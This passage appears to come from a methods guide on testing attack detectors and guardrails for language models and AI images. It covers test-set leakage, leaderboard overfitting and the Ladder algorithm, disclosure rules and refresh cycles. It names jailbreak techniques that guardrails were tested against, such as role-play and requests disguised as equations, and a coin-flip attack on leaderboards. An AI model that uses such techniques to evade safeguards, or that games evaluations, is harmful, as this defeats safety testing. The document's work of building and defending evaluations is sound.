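| Route | Safeguard | What it doesn't stop |
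|---|---|---|
| A hosted detector logs the test queries | Running the detector offline on the tester's machines | Vendors that refuse to hand over the detector |
| The tester publishes examples | Publishing only attacks that will never count again, and retiring their whole families | Developers guessing what else is in the set |
| The tester sends missed attacks back to vendors | Waiting until after the last planned use | Vendors finding the same attacks elsewhere |
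| Labellers also work for a vendor | Encrypted files, a list of who has the key, and a ban on such work during the test | A labeller who has the key and breaks the rules |
| Web crawlers collect the files as training data | Encrypted archives and marker strings | Copies that someone decrypts and reposts without the marker |
| The tester reports many scores on the same set | Using the set once, or limiting feedback | A vendor that enters under several names |

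If a vendor won't hand over its detector, the tester can ask for a contract that forbids storing the test queries or training on them. Outsiders can rarely check whether the vendor complies. The tester can also use an ordinary customer account and mix the attacks with benign inputs, which makes the test harder to spot. This gives less protection to attacks the detector flags, because the vendor's staff may review flagged queries anyway.

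A marker string is a long random code that the tester puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any page that contains it. If a language model can complete the code from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on the files. If it can't, that proves little, since a model doesn't memorise everything it trains on. The tester can't run this check on a detector that returns only a score, but may be able to run it on the base model.

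Antivirus testers often send vendors the malware that their products missed. AV-Comparatives' *Vendors' reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that, 100 days after one of its September tests, many vendors had added detection for every file they had missed. Six had added detection for only about 90% of their misses, which brought their detection rates on the whole set to between 99.2% and 99.9%. A second test on the same files would have made all these products look nearly perfect.

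AV-Comparatives also checked one well-known vendor that was not in its public tests and had received no samples. That vendor, too, had later added detection for about 90% of the samples it had missed. One vendor is weak evidence, but the result suggests that vendors obtain circulating malware within months even if the tester doesn't share its samples. An attack written for a private contest could stay unknown to them for longer.

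### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Scores alone can leak a test set's labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests where entrants label a set of inputs and learn only the share they got right.

Suppose the hidden set has 1,000 inputs, half of them attacks. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of labels, each made by flipping a coin for every input. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points. The entrant keeps the 500 or so lists that scored at least 50%, which average about 51.3%, and labels each input by majority vote among them. The combined list scores about 71% on the leaderboard. The same method gets about 50% on new inputs, because it uses no information about attacks.

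Each list the entrant keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden inputs. Rounding the scores offers little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the organisers round to steps of 1/√n, about three points in this example.

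Hiding the inputs doesn't prevent the attack either. An entrant who has to submit a program can write one that scrambles each input into a number and flags the input if the number is even. Changing the scrambling rule for each submission produces the same kind of coin flips on inputs the entrant has never seen.

Few developers would do this on purpose, but an honest team does something similar if it tries 200 blocklist rules one at a time and keeps every rule that raises the test set score.

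### How the Ladder works

The algorithm that Blum and Hardt propose, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only for a clear improvement. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and needs a margin η (eta), which the organisers choose in advance:

1. Start with no published error rate.
2. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden set.
3. If it is lower than the last published rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
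4. Otherwise, publish the old rate again.

The first submission always gets a score. The next table shows an invented run with a margin of two points.

| Submission | Error on the hidden set | Has to be below | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 19.5% | 14% | 16% |

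The second submission was better than the first and the sixth was much worse than the fifth, but the score shown to the entrant didn't change either time. This makes submitting coin flips nearly useless. Among 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight on average will beat all the earlier ones, even if no margin is required, so the entrant has only those few useful lists to combine instead of 500.

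The Ladder's guarantee covers the best submission so far, not each submission separately. After t submissions, for any tolerance ε:

P(|best true error − published error| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

Entrants may base each submission on all the earlier answers. With a well-chosen margin, the error in the published rate shrinks in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 10,000 hidden inputs and 1,000 submissions, even the best margin gives a 95% bound of about 16 percentage points. If the developers had fixed all 1,000 detectors in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would give 2.3 percentage points. The Ladder's bound must hold even against the most cunning entrant possible, and its results in practice are much better.

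Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 4,000 hidden labels and used another 8,000 as a check. An ordinary leaderboard reported a strongly biased error rate, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. The error rate published by the Ladder was off by no more than chance would explain, even when the attack was adapted to it.

This experiment used a version that calculates its margin as s/√n, where n is the number of test inputs and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the new submission's errors and the old one's. Suppose two detectors give different verdicts on 40 of 1,000 inputs, and the new one is right on 25 of them. Its error is one percentage point lower, which exceeds the margin of about 0.6 points, so it gets a new score. The margin is narrow because the detectors agree on the other 960 inputs.

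"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Entrants had overfitted very little, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to that kind of contest. It doesn't show how entrants would have behaved if they had received less feedback.

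### Weaknesses of the Ladder and the reusable holdout

Every new score from the Ladder still reveals that the latest change helped on the hidden set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* describes an attack that exploits this by building a model one feature at a time. The attacker tries every feature, keeps the last one that produced a new score, then tries all the others in combination with it, and so on. The test used simulated data with 120 examples, about a third of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 features unrelated to the answer. After ten rounds, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, although its true error was close to 1.

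The attack takes almost 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would stop it. The paper proposes publishing an average score over random resamples of the hidden data instead of the exact score, which makes small lucky gains harder to recognise.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise both to the comparison with the old score and to the new score. With n hidden inputs, the guaranteed error bound then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many inputs instead of eight times. Hardt also proves that no method can improve on the cube-root rate if its published scores stay close to the measured ones, as the Ladder's do. He notes that resampling can help in practice but has no better guarantee than the original Ladder.

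Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different tool in 2015, the reusable holdout. A program holds both the training data and the hidden data, and developers query it for statistics such as a detector's error rate. If the two datasets give nearly the same result, the program returns the one from the training data, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If the results differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the result from the hidden data with some noise added, and counts it towards a fixed limit on such results.

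The reusable holdout can answer many kinds of question, while the Ladder only tracks the best score. But according to Blum and Hardt, no practical algorithm can stay accurate on more than about n² questions about n hidden inputs if each question may depend on earlier answers. This result relies on a standard assumption about which computations are hard. For 1,000 hidden inputs, the limit is around a million questions, which few testers would reach.

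A bigger problem for attack detectors is that the reusable holdout assumes the training data and the hidden data come from the same source. If the hidden attacks are newer, drift alone can make the answers from the two datasets differ on nearly every question, which soon uses up the budget.

Both tools are useful for a leaderboard that stays open for months, but a tester who runs each frozen detector once and publishes a single score needs neither. The Ladder needs one record per team, so an entrant with ten accounts gets ten times the feedback. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard.

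### Testing in private and publishing the best score

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Visitors supply new prompts every day, so there is no fixed test set to memorise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some developers could still gain an advantage.

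The site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. Part of the benefit is legitimate, because choosing the best of 27 different models is ordinary development. The rest is luck, as in the best-of-100 example. If 27 equally good detectors each catch 90% of attacks, the best of them will score about 94% on a test set of 200 attacks.

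The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's test prompts, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. When the team increased the share of the site's data in a model's training set from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a developer could gain, but doesn't prove that any company trained its models this way. The vendor of a hosted detector is in a similar position, since every test adds new attacks to its logs.

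Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and say they also entered private versions of their own to measure the effect. In December 2024, after their first enquiries, the site's organisers published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate, but the researchers report that the disparities continued.

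"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. Private testing would continue, because developers have good reasons to try out a model anonymously before its release. In a detector test, publishing every result matters more than the limit, because a reader who knows that a vendor entered 27 versions can take that into account when judging its best score.

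### Who holds the set

The organisation that holds a test set may depend on the companies it tests. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, when other leading models solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the collection, and that its contract had prevented Epoch AI from saying so until the day of the announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the payment.

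The dispute began with a complaint on the forum LessWrong, titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In a reply, Epoch AI's associate director Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. He said there was a "verbal agreement" not to train on them, and that a separate holdout was "unseen-by-OpenAI".

The FrontierMath holdout would be only partly hidden from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns all 300 problems it commissioned, and Epoch AI was still finalising a holdout of 50. OpenAI would receive the text of those 50 but not the solutions.

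The tester of an attack detector has to withhold the inputs as well as the labels, because anyone who reads a jailbreak can usually recognize it as an attack. In mathematics, withholding only the solutions gives some protection, since solving one problem can take an expert days.

Epoch AI later held back 20 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier entirely. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the company's access to the other 28, they should have done worse on these 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro did better on them, solving 10 of the 20 hidden problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the hidden problems and 25% of the others.

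In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked and 52% of the others. With 53 problems in the smaller group, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 15 points. The data therefore don't show that OpenAI's access helped, but a sizeable benefit remains possible. The hidden problems in the hardest tier may have been easier.

The organisation that holds FrontierMath had a single large customer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for all organisations that hide some part of how they test. The term covers public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena as well as companies such as Scale AI that write their own test questions. For any of them, a reader needs to know who paid, who owns the data, and which developers have seen which parts of it.

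### Rules for testers and vendors

Antivirus testers have written rules for these situations. The main document is AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*, whose version 1.2 dates from 2019. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) follows version 1.3.

Under version 1.2, the tester announces a test plan between two months and five business days before the test starts. The plan describes where the samples come from and how the tester will check them, but should not be so detailed that vendors can influence the result. Showing the samples in advance to some vendors but not others counts as unfair. If the tester uses a malware feed that some vendors can also get, it must disclose this. The final report should state which products the tester knows had earlier exposure to the samples, how the test was funded, and what other services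 the tester sells to vendors.

Vendors that formally take part must disclose any feature that interferes with accurate testing, such as one that reacts to file or folder names that testers are known to use, and any important differences between the product under test and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a version built to do well in a test a "golden sample". During the test, no vendor may change its product with the "specific intent" of affecting the result, though ordinary updates are allowed. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a change from an ordinary update, because a vendor that sees a test file in its logs and adds a signature the next day can say that it does this with every new file.

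Sharing evidence with vendors conflicts with keeping the test set secret. AMTSO advises testers to choose samples that they can give to vendors for checking, or at least to provide enough evidence for vendors to verify the verdicts and fix their products. Its test plan template has a standard section on sharing evidence (AMTSO, 2020). Once a tester has shared samples, it can't use them again as unseen attacks. Sharing samples therefore suits antivirus testing, where new malware arrives every day, better than a field in which 200 good attacks may take months to collect.

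Testers may also restrict evidence and the right to dispute results to vendors that pay for consultancy. If these limits kept some vendors from taking part in disputes, the tester must disclose that with the published scores. Compliance with the standard is mainly a sign of openness, and AMTSO states that it does not guarantee accurate results.

### A benchmark that withholds its attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks, shares much less. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models with jailbreaks made from 264 harmful requests. They tested models rather than detectors, but they had to make the same decisions about disclosure. They keep material secret because attackers could use published jailbreaks and developers could train on them.

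| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Categories, and how the team chose them | The specific attacks, prompts and code |
| Scoring | Rules for judging answers, and the judges' measured error rates | The judge models, their prompts and thresholds |
| Results | Overall grade for each model, and averages across models for each type of harm | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |

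MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. The review is a useful check, but the reviewer is not fully independent because it belongs to MLCommons.

The team also had a statistical reason for withholding the detailed results. Each type of harm had only 24 original requests, and the automated judges made more errors than the team's target allowed. Maple and colleagues plan to publish each model's detailed results once they can give margins of error that include the judges' mistakes.

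Although the test set is secret, the team took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer may have trained on many of them without knowing which ones the benchmark uses.

Keeping the test set private can make results harder for outsiders to explain. For example, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without jailbreaks to 18.7% with them, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judges may have made mistakes. Someone who could read the prompts and answers might be able to tell which, but outsiders have to wait for MLCommons or an auditor to find out.

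### Checking labels that outsiders can't see

Hidden sets can contain many errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Publication might have exposed the errors sooner, but few people can check research-level mathematics, and Epoch AI, which holds the set, found them itself.

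Attack labels are easier to check, but mistakes still distort the result. If 10 of 200 supposed attacks are really harmless, a detector that judges every input correctly will appear to catch 95% of attacks, while one that flags everything will appear to catch 100%.

Vendor disputes correct only some labeling errors. When a harmless prompt is mislabeled as an attack, a vendor has good reason to dispute the label if its detector let the prompt through, but none if its detector flagged the prompt and got credit for it. Corrections from disputes alone will therefore tend to raise scores, so the tester should also recheck a random sample of undisputed inputs.

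Releasing part of the test set lets anyone check the labels. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, which splits more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official one. For a set of attacks, the tester should release whole families, chosen at random. Developers will train on the released part, so it can't count towards later scores.

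An independent auditor can check the hidden part by labeling a random sample without seeing the tester's labels or any detector's verdicts, then publishing the rate of disagreement. If the auditor finds no labeling errors in 150 independent inputs, the true error rate is probably below 2%, by the same reasoning as for false alarms. The auditor shouldn't work for a vendor, because they will also know the attacks.

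The tester can also publish a hash of the complete set, including the labels, before running any detector. One hash for the whole archive is safer than one for each prompt, because a developer could hash known jailbreaks and look for matches among the individual hashes. When a newer set has replaced this one, the tester releases the files, and anyone can confirm that nobody changed a label after seeing the results. Some attacks, such as working jailbreaks for questions about weapons, may still be too dangerous to release, so an auditor can compare the hash instead and report the result.

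## Keeping the test set current and its editions comparable

A test set goes out of date even if it never leaks. Suppose a tester collects attacks from January to March and runs them on a detector frozen in December. In June, another company releases its own detector. Its developers haven't seen the test set, but they read the same forums as the tester and may have trained on many of the same attacks, so the set is a post-freeze test only of the December detector. To test newer detectors, the tester needs new editions of the set, and then has to compare scores that come from different attacks.

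### Which pairs count as unseen

An edition is unseen only in relation to a particular detector. The tester can mark each pair by comparing the detector's freeze date with the dates of the edition:

| Detector's freeze date | Mark | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the earliest attack in the edition appeared | Unseen | Post-freeze result |
| During the collection period | Partly unseen | Post-freeze result for the attacks that appeared after the freeze |
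| After collection, before publication | Possibly seen | Held-back result, reported separately |
| After publication | Seen | Check on known attacks |

The freeze date can't be earlier than the release of the base model. For a hosted detector, the tester should mark every version the vendor releases from the day of the run onward as "seen", since the vendor may have logged the attacks.

A frozen detector gets no further training, so test data that was unseen when it was frozen stays unseen. Every later edition is therefore a fair test of the December detector, though the detector will be increasingly out of date.

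LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, labels each of its contest problems with a release date so that users can test a model on problems newer than its training data, according to LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6*. Dating each attack in the same way lets a tester evaluate a detector that was frozen halfway through an edition's collection, using only the attacks dated after the freeze. When comparing two detectors, the tester should use only attacks newer than both.

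### The refresh cycle

1. **Collect.** Once every entrant has published a hash, the tester gathers attacks and benign inputs for a period fixed in advance.
2. **Seal.** The tester labels the inputs, removes copies of attacks from earlier editions and publishes a hash of the finished set.
3. **Score.** The tester runs all the frozen detectors, old and new, and stores the score for every input.
4. **Publish.** The tester releases the edition that this one replaces, apart from anything too dangerous to share.
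5. **Start again.** New detectors register their hashes before the next collection period begins.

Publishing a retired edition lets outsiders check its labels and gives developers new training data. Little is lost, because detectors frozen after the edition was collected could not have had a post-freeze result on it anyway.

A tester can also replace the test set gradually. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe LiveBench, a test of language models with about 1,000 questions, many based on recent competitions, papers and news articles. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the new questions private for a month. At that rate, the whole test would be replaced in about six months.

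Replacing the attacks gradually spreads out the work but makes the total score harder to interpret. If a detector is frozen just before an update, five-sixths of the attacks in the updated set would be old enough to have been in its training data. The tester would have to report the score on the newest sixth separately. That sixth has only 167 attacks, so the score would have a margin of error of more than five percentage points either way, even if all of them are independent.

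### How long to collect

The best interval depends on how fast detectors lose accuracy and how many new attack families turn up. Suppose a detector catches about 85% of new attacks and loses 1.5 points a month, and the tester finds 15 new families a month and takes five attacks from each. With the design effect of 3 used earlier, the choices look like this:

| Collection period | Families | Attacks | 95% margin | Drift during the period |
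|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 | 75 | ±14 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 months | 60 | 300 | ±7 points | 6 points |
| 8 months | 120 | 600 | ±5 points | 12 points |

Four months is a reasonable interval between editions here, because the margin of error and the drift in the detection rate are then about equal. A monthly edition would be so noisy that it could reveal only a collapse in the rate, while an eight-month edition would give a fairly precise average of a rate that had changed a lot over the period. Antivirus testers can work much faster, and Virus Bulletin could fill a test set every week.

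Labelling time limits the size of an edition more than its frequency. If two people each spend five minutes on an attack, 300 attacks take 50 hours, plus time for benign inputs and rejected candidates. A tester who doesn't have that much time should take fewer attacks from each family before dropping any families. With three per family instead of five, the four-month edition shrinks from 300 attacks to 180, but its effective sample size falls only from 100 to 90.

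Drift can also be sudden, as when a new type of image generator comes out. The analysis plan can allow an extra edition after such an event, but the trigger should come from outside the test. If the tester adds an edition whenever a detector does badly, the results will exaggerate how often detectors fail.

### When too few new attacks appear

A new edition of a test set can be much smaller than the first. *RealClawBench* (2026) turns logs of developers working with AI agents into test tasks. Its procedure produced 281 tasks from 76,155 logged items in the first period. The same procedure produced 34 tasks from 11,638 items in a later period. The paper correctly concludes that the procedure still works on later logs, but a success rate near 50% on 34 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

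If an edition has fewer attacks than the analysis plan requires, the tester can extend the collection period or combine the edition with the next one. Combined results count as post-freeze only for detectors developed without either part. The tester should make this decision before running any detector, so that it depends only on the number of attacks.

When there are too few new attacks, the tester shouldn't make up the number with reposts or light rewrites. Attacks from a bounty or from the tester can help, but they need a separate score. The shortage is also worth reporting, because attackers may have had little reason to invent new methods while their old ones still work. In that case, an operator should care more about the detection rate on known attacks.

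### Comparing detectors across editions

Suppose detector A was frozen before edition 1, and detector B between the two editions:

| | Edition 1 | Edition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 88% | 80% |
| Detector B | Possibly seen | 86% |

If each company advertises the score from its detector's first test, A has 88% and B has 86%, so B seems two points worse. But B's score comes from edition 2, which neither had seen and on which A would have scored only 80%. On that edition, B is six points better.

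B's score on edition 1 can be estimated from A's scores on both editions, but only by assuming that edition 2 is harder for B in the way it is for A. A did eight points better on edition 1, so adding eight points to B's 86% gives 94%. Alternatively, A missed 12% of edition 1 and 20% of edition 2, and reducing B's misses in the same proportion gives a detection rate of 91.6%. The assumption behind both estimates may well be false, since attackers could have spent the months between the editions learning to evade A while B's developers trained on the resulting attacks.

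The shared edition also allows a paired comparison, which is more precise than a comparison across editions. Suppose the edition has 200 independent attacks, and B catches 16 that A misses while A catches four that B misses. The 95% interval for B's lead is then 1.7 to 10.3 points. The interval for A's eight-point fall between two editions of that size is wider, at 0.9 to 15.1 points.

All of this requires the tester to still have a working copy of A, so the archive from the freeze should include the software needed to run it. Running an old detector on a few hundred new attacks takes little effort compared with labelling them. Hosted detectors are the main difficulty, since a vendor can switch off an old version at any time. A tester can guard against this by including a few downloadable detectors of different designs in every edition.

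If A is no longer available for edition 3, the tester could add C's lead over B on that edition to B's lead over A on edition 2. This assumes that B's lead over A hasn't changed, and each further link adds sampling error. White and colleagues planned to keep the best or most popular 40–50 models on their leaderboard, with about two versions from each model family. This limit keeps the monthly work manageable, but a detector test should also keep a few old reference detectors, however badly they now score.

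### Corrections and version numbers

Correcting a label changes scores, just as a new edition does. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, records in its release history which scores readers may compare. When the developers changed the format of nine questions, they reran every model on them. When they later corrected one answer to match a current guideline, they rescored the stored replies without rerunning the models. Releases that only added models left the existing scores comparable.

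People who test detectors can do the same if they store each detector's score for every input. Correcting a label then only requires recalculating the results from the stored scores, while replacing an attack requires running every detector on the new one.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, allows comparisons only within one official release. Each release fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, code and operating system. The developers make any corrections in a new release and leave the old one unchanged.

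### Anchor items

A tester can repeat some of the same attacks, called anchors, in every edition. If an old detector is no longer available, the tester can still compare its stored results on the anchors with a new detector's. Anchors can also help the tester find faults in the setup, because a frozen detector that runs offline should normally give them the same scores every time.

Anchors, the test items kept from one edition to the next, become less useful with age. They are older than each new detector's freeze date, so its developers may have trained on them or on similar attacks. If the newer detector B scores 95% on the anchors and the older detector A scores 88%, B may be better, or its developers may only have had more opportunity to train on them. The anchors may also represent techniques that attackers have abandoned. The tester should report anchor scores separately and replace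 a few anchors at a time so that successive editions still overlap.

Overlap between versions can make a benchmark look more stable than it is. White and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions of LiveBench. But the first update only added 90 questions, for a total of 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Most questions in each new version came from the previous one, so models were bound to rank in nearly the same order.

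Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates, which White and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark is getting harder. If every question had counted equally, this would mean that models scored roughly five points lower on the 222 new questions than on the old ones. But the team aims to replace easy tasks, so the fall is weak evidence of whether the models had memorised the old questions.

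### Whether live benchmarks stay live

LiveBench has grown since 2024. The original paper describes 18 tasks in six categories, while *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of state-of-the-art results, counts 21 datasets in seven categories on the leaderboard and repeats the plan for monthly updates. The growth is evidence that updates continued, but not that they came every month. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page describes periodic releases, each with fixed tasks and scoring rules, so readers should compare scores only within a release.

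Updates to LiveCodeBench appear to have slowed or stopped. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) still used two "recent" sets of LiveCodeBench problems, one from August 2024 to February 2025 and the other from February to May 2025. The paper describes the benchmark as continuously updated and says that it inherently prevents contamination, but these sets can't prevent it for a model trained on data from after May 2025.

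Users can still tell from the release dates which models the problems can fairly test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page lists 1,055 items and provides results for individual items. Anyone can use such results and the release dates to recalculate a model's score for a chosen period without running the model again.

### New image sets that are not editions

Image detection has several up-to-date test sets from 2026, but a new set is not necessarily a new edition of an old one. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built *DailyBench* with images from recent generators such as Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Despite the benchmark's name, they don't add images every day. They call it a snapshot and promise future versions with more generators.

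Detectors that scored 91–96% on GenImage, a benchmark whose newest generator dates from 2022, scored only 52–79% on DailyBench's fully generated images. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracies on real and fake images. Some of the drop may come from selection, because Jiang and colleagues kept only images that a program rated as attractive. Training on images from one newer generator, Qwen-Image, raised the LTD detector's score from 56.0% to 92.8%. DailyBench also includes images from a version of Qwen-Image, so part of the gain may come from recognising a familiar generator.

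*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. Most of the 15 older detectors downloaded for the study performed close to chance, and three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images. This is close to a post-freeze test for detectors frozen before these generators came out.

Ding and colleagues trained on 5% of the images and tested on the other 95%, with all 26 generators in both parts. The higher scores after retraining, and the 88.5% accuracy of their own detector, therefore measure how well detectors recognise images from generators they were trained on, not from new ones. Training on the 2025 generators and testing on those from 2026 would have made a temporal holdout, similar to the one Pellegrini and colleagues built from older generators.

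Scores on AIGI-26 and DailyBench can't be combined into one timeline because the benchmarks differ in their generators, prompts and selection rules. After training on AIGI-26, LTD had an accuracy of 87.1% on that benchmark and 51.9% on DailyBench, although both contain recent images. To show change over time, successive editions of a test set need the same construction rules, as *RealClawBench* had for its two periods.

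Different versions of a detector can share a name. LTD's scores of 92.8% and 51.9% come from versions trained on different images, and the two teams may also have tested different parts of DailyBench. The benchmark's version matters too. Ding and colleagues cite the sixth version of the DailyBench paper, revised on 22 October 2026.

### A guardrail that updates itself

When a detector changes every few days, it is hard to keep the test independent of the updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in front of customers' language models. When staff confirm a new kind of failure, they give at least 30 examples to a system of language models. The system writes about 4,000 similar harmful and harmless training samples, checks them and retrains the guardrail. A round takes 16–24 hours, including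 about two hours of staff time. The old manual process took 40–90 hours.

The paper follows six rounds between April and June 2026. The next table gives the F1 on each threat just before and just after the update that dealt with it. The last column, calculated from the size of each test set, is the score a guardrail would get by flagging everything.

| Threat | F1 before | F1 after | F1 from flagging everything |
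|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 70% |
| False claims about territory | 24.6% | 99.0% | 69% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% | 82% |
| Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 80% |
| Requests disguised as equations | 68.7% | 97.0% | 62% |

The test prompts were separate from the training data. They came mostly from customer traffic, and the team held out the examples that started each round. But the threats were not independent of the updates. Each threat is in the test because the guardrail had failed on it, and the team then trained the next version specifically to recognise it. The scores after each update therefore show that the repair worked on new examples of a known problem.

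The developers also seem to have used the test sets to decide when a version was ready. They required an F1 of at least 95% on the new threat. In two rounds, the first attempt scored only 92.7% and 93.5%, so they added another stage of training. These scores appear among the test results.

The scores before each update are closer to a post-freeze result, and half of them are worse than flagging everything. They probably underestimate performance on new attacks in general, because threats that the guardrail handled well never entered the test. They also give some idea of how much one update helps with the next problem. On the five later threats, the last version before the relevant update scored 3 to 11 points higher than the original guardrail, a modest gain compared with training on the threat itself.

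Ming and colleagues added three sets of attacks reproduced from published research. With the update on equations, F1 rose from 77.3% to 92.4% on the set that expresses harmful requests in formal logic. This is better evidence that the guardrail learned the technique and not just the habits of Sangfor's customers, although the update was aimed at that technique.

The team also tracked every version on six public benchmarks as anchors. The first and last versions differ by about three points at most, so the updates did no obvious harm to the guardrail's general ability. But the anchor scores did not reveal weaknesses against the new threats, since the version that scored 24.6% on false claims about territory did about as well on the anchors as any other version.

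An independent test would collect every new threat from outside sources, whether or not the guardrail caught it, and score the guardrail's current version on those threats before the next update. Sangfor faced 15 threats in two months, or about one every four days, so each version would be tested on too few to give a useful result. The tester would have to pool results from many versions, as in the weekly antivirus tests described earlier.
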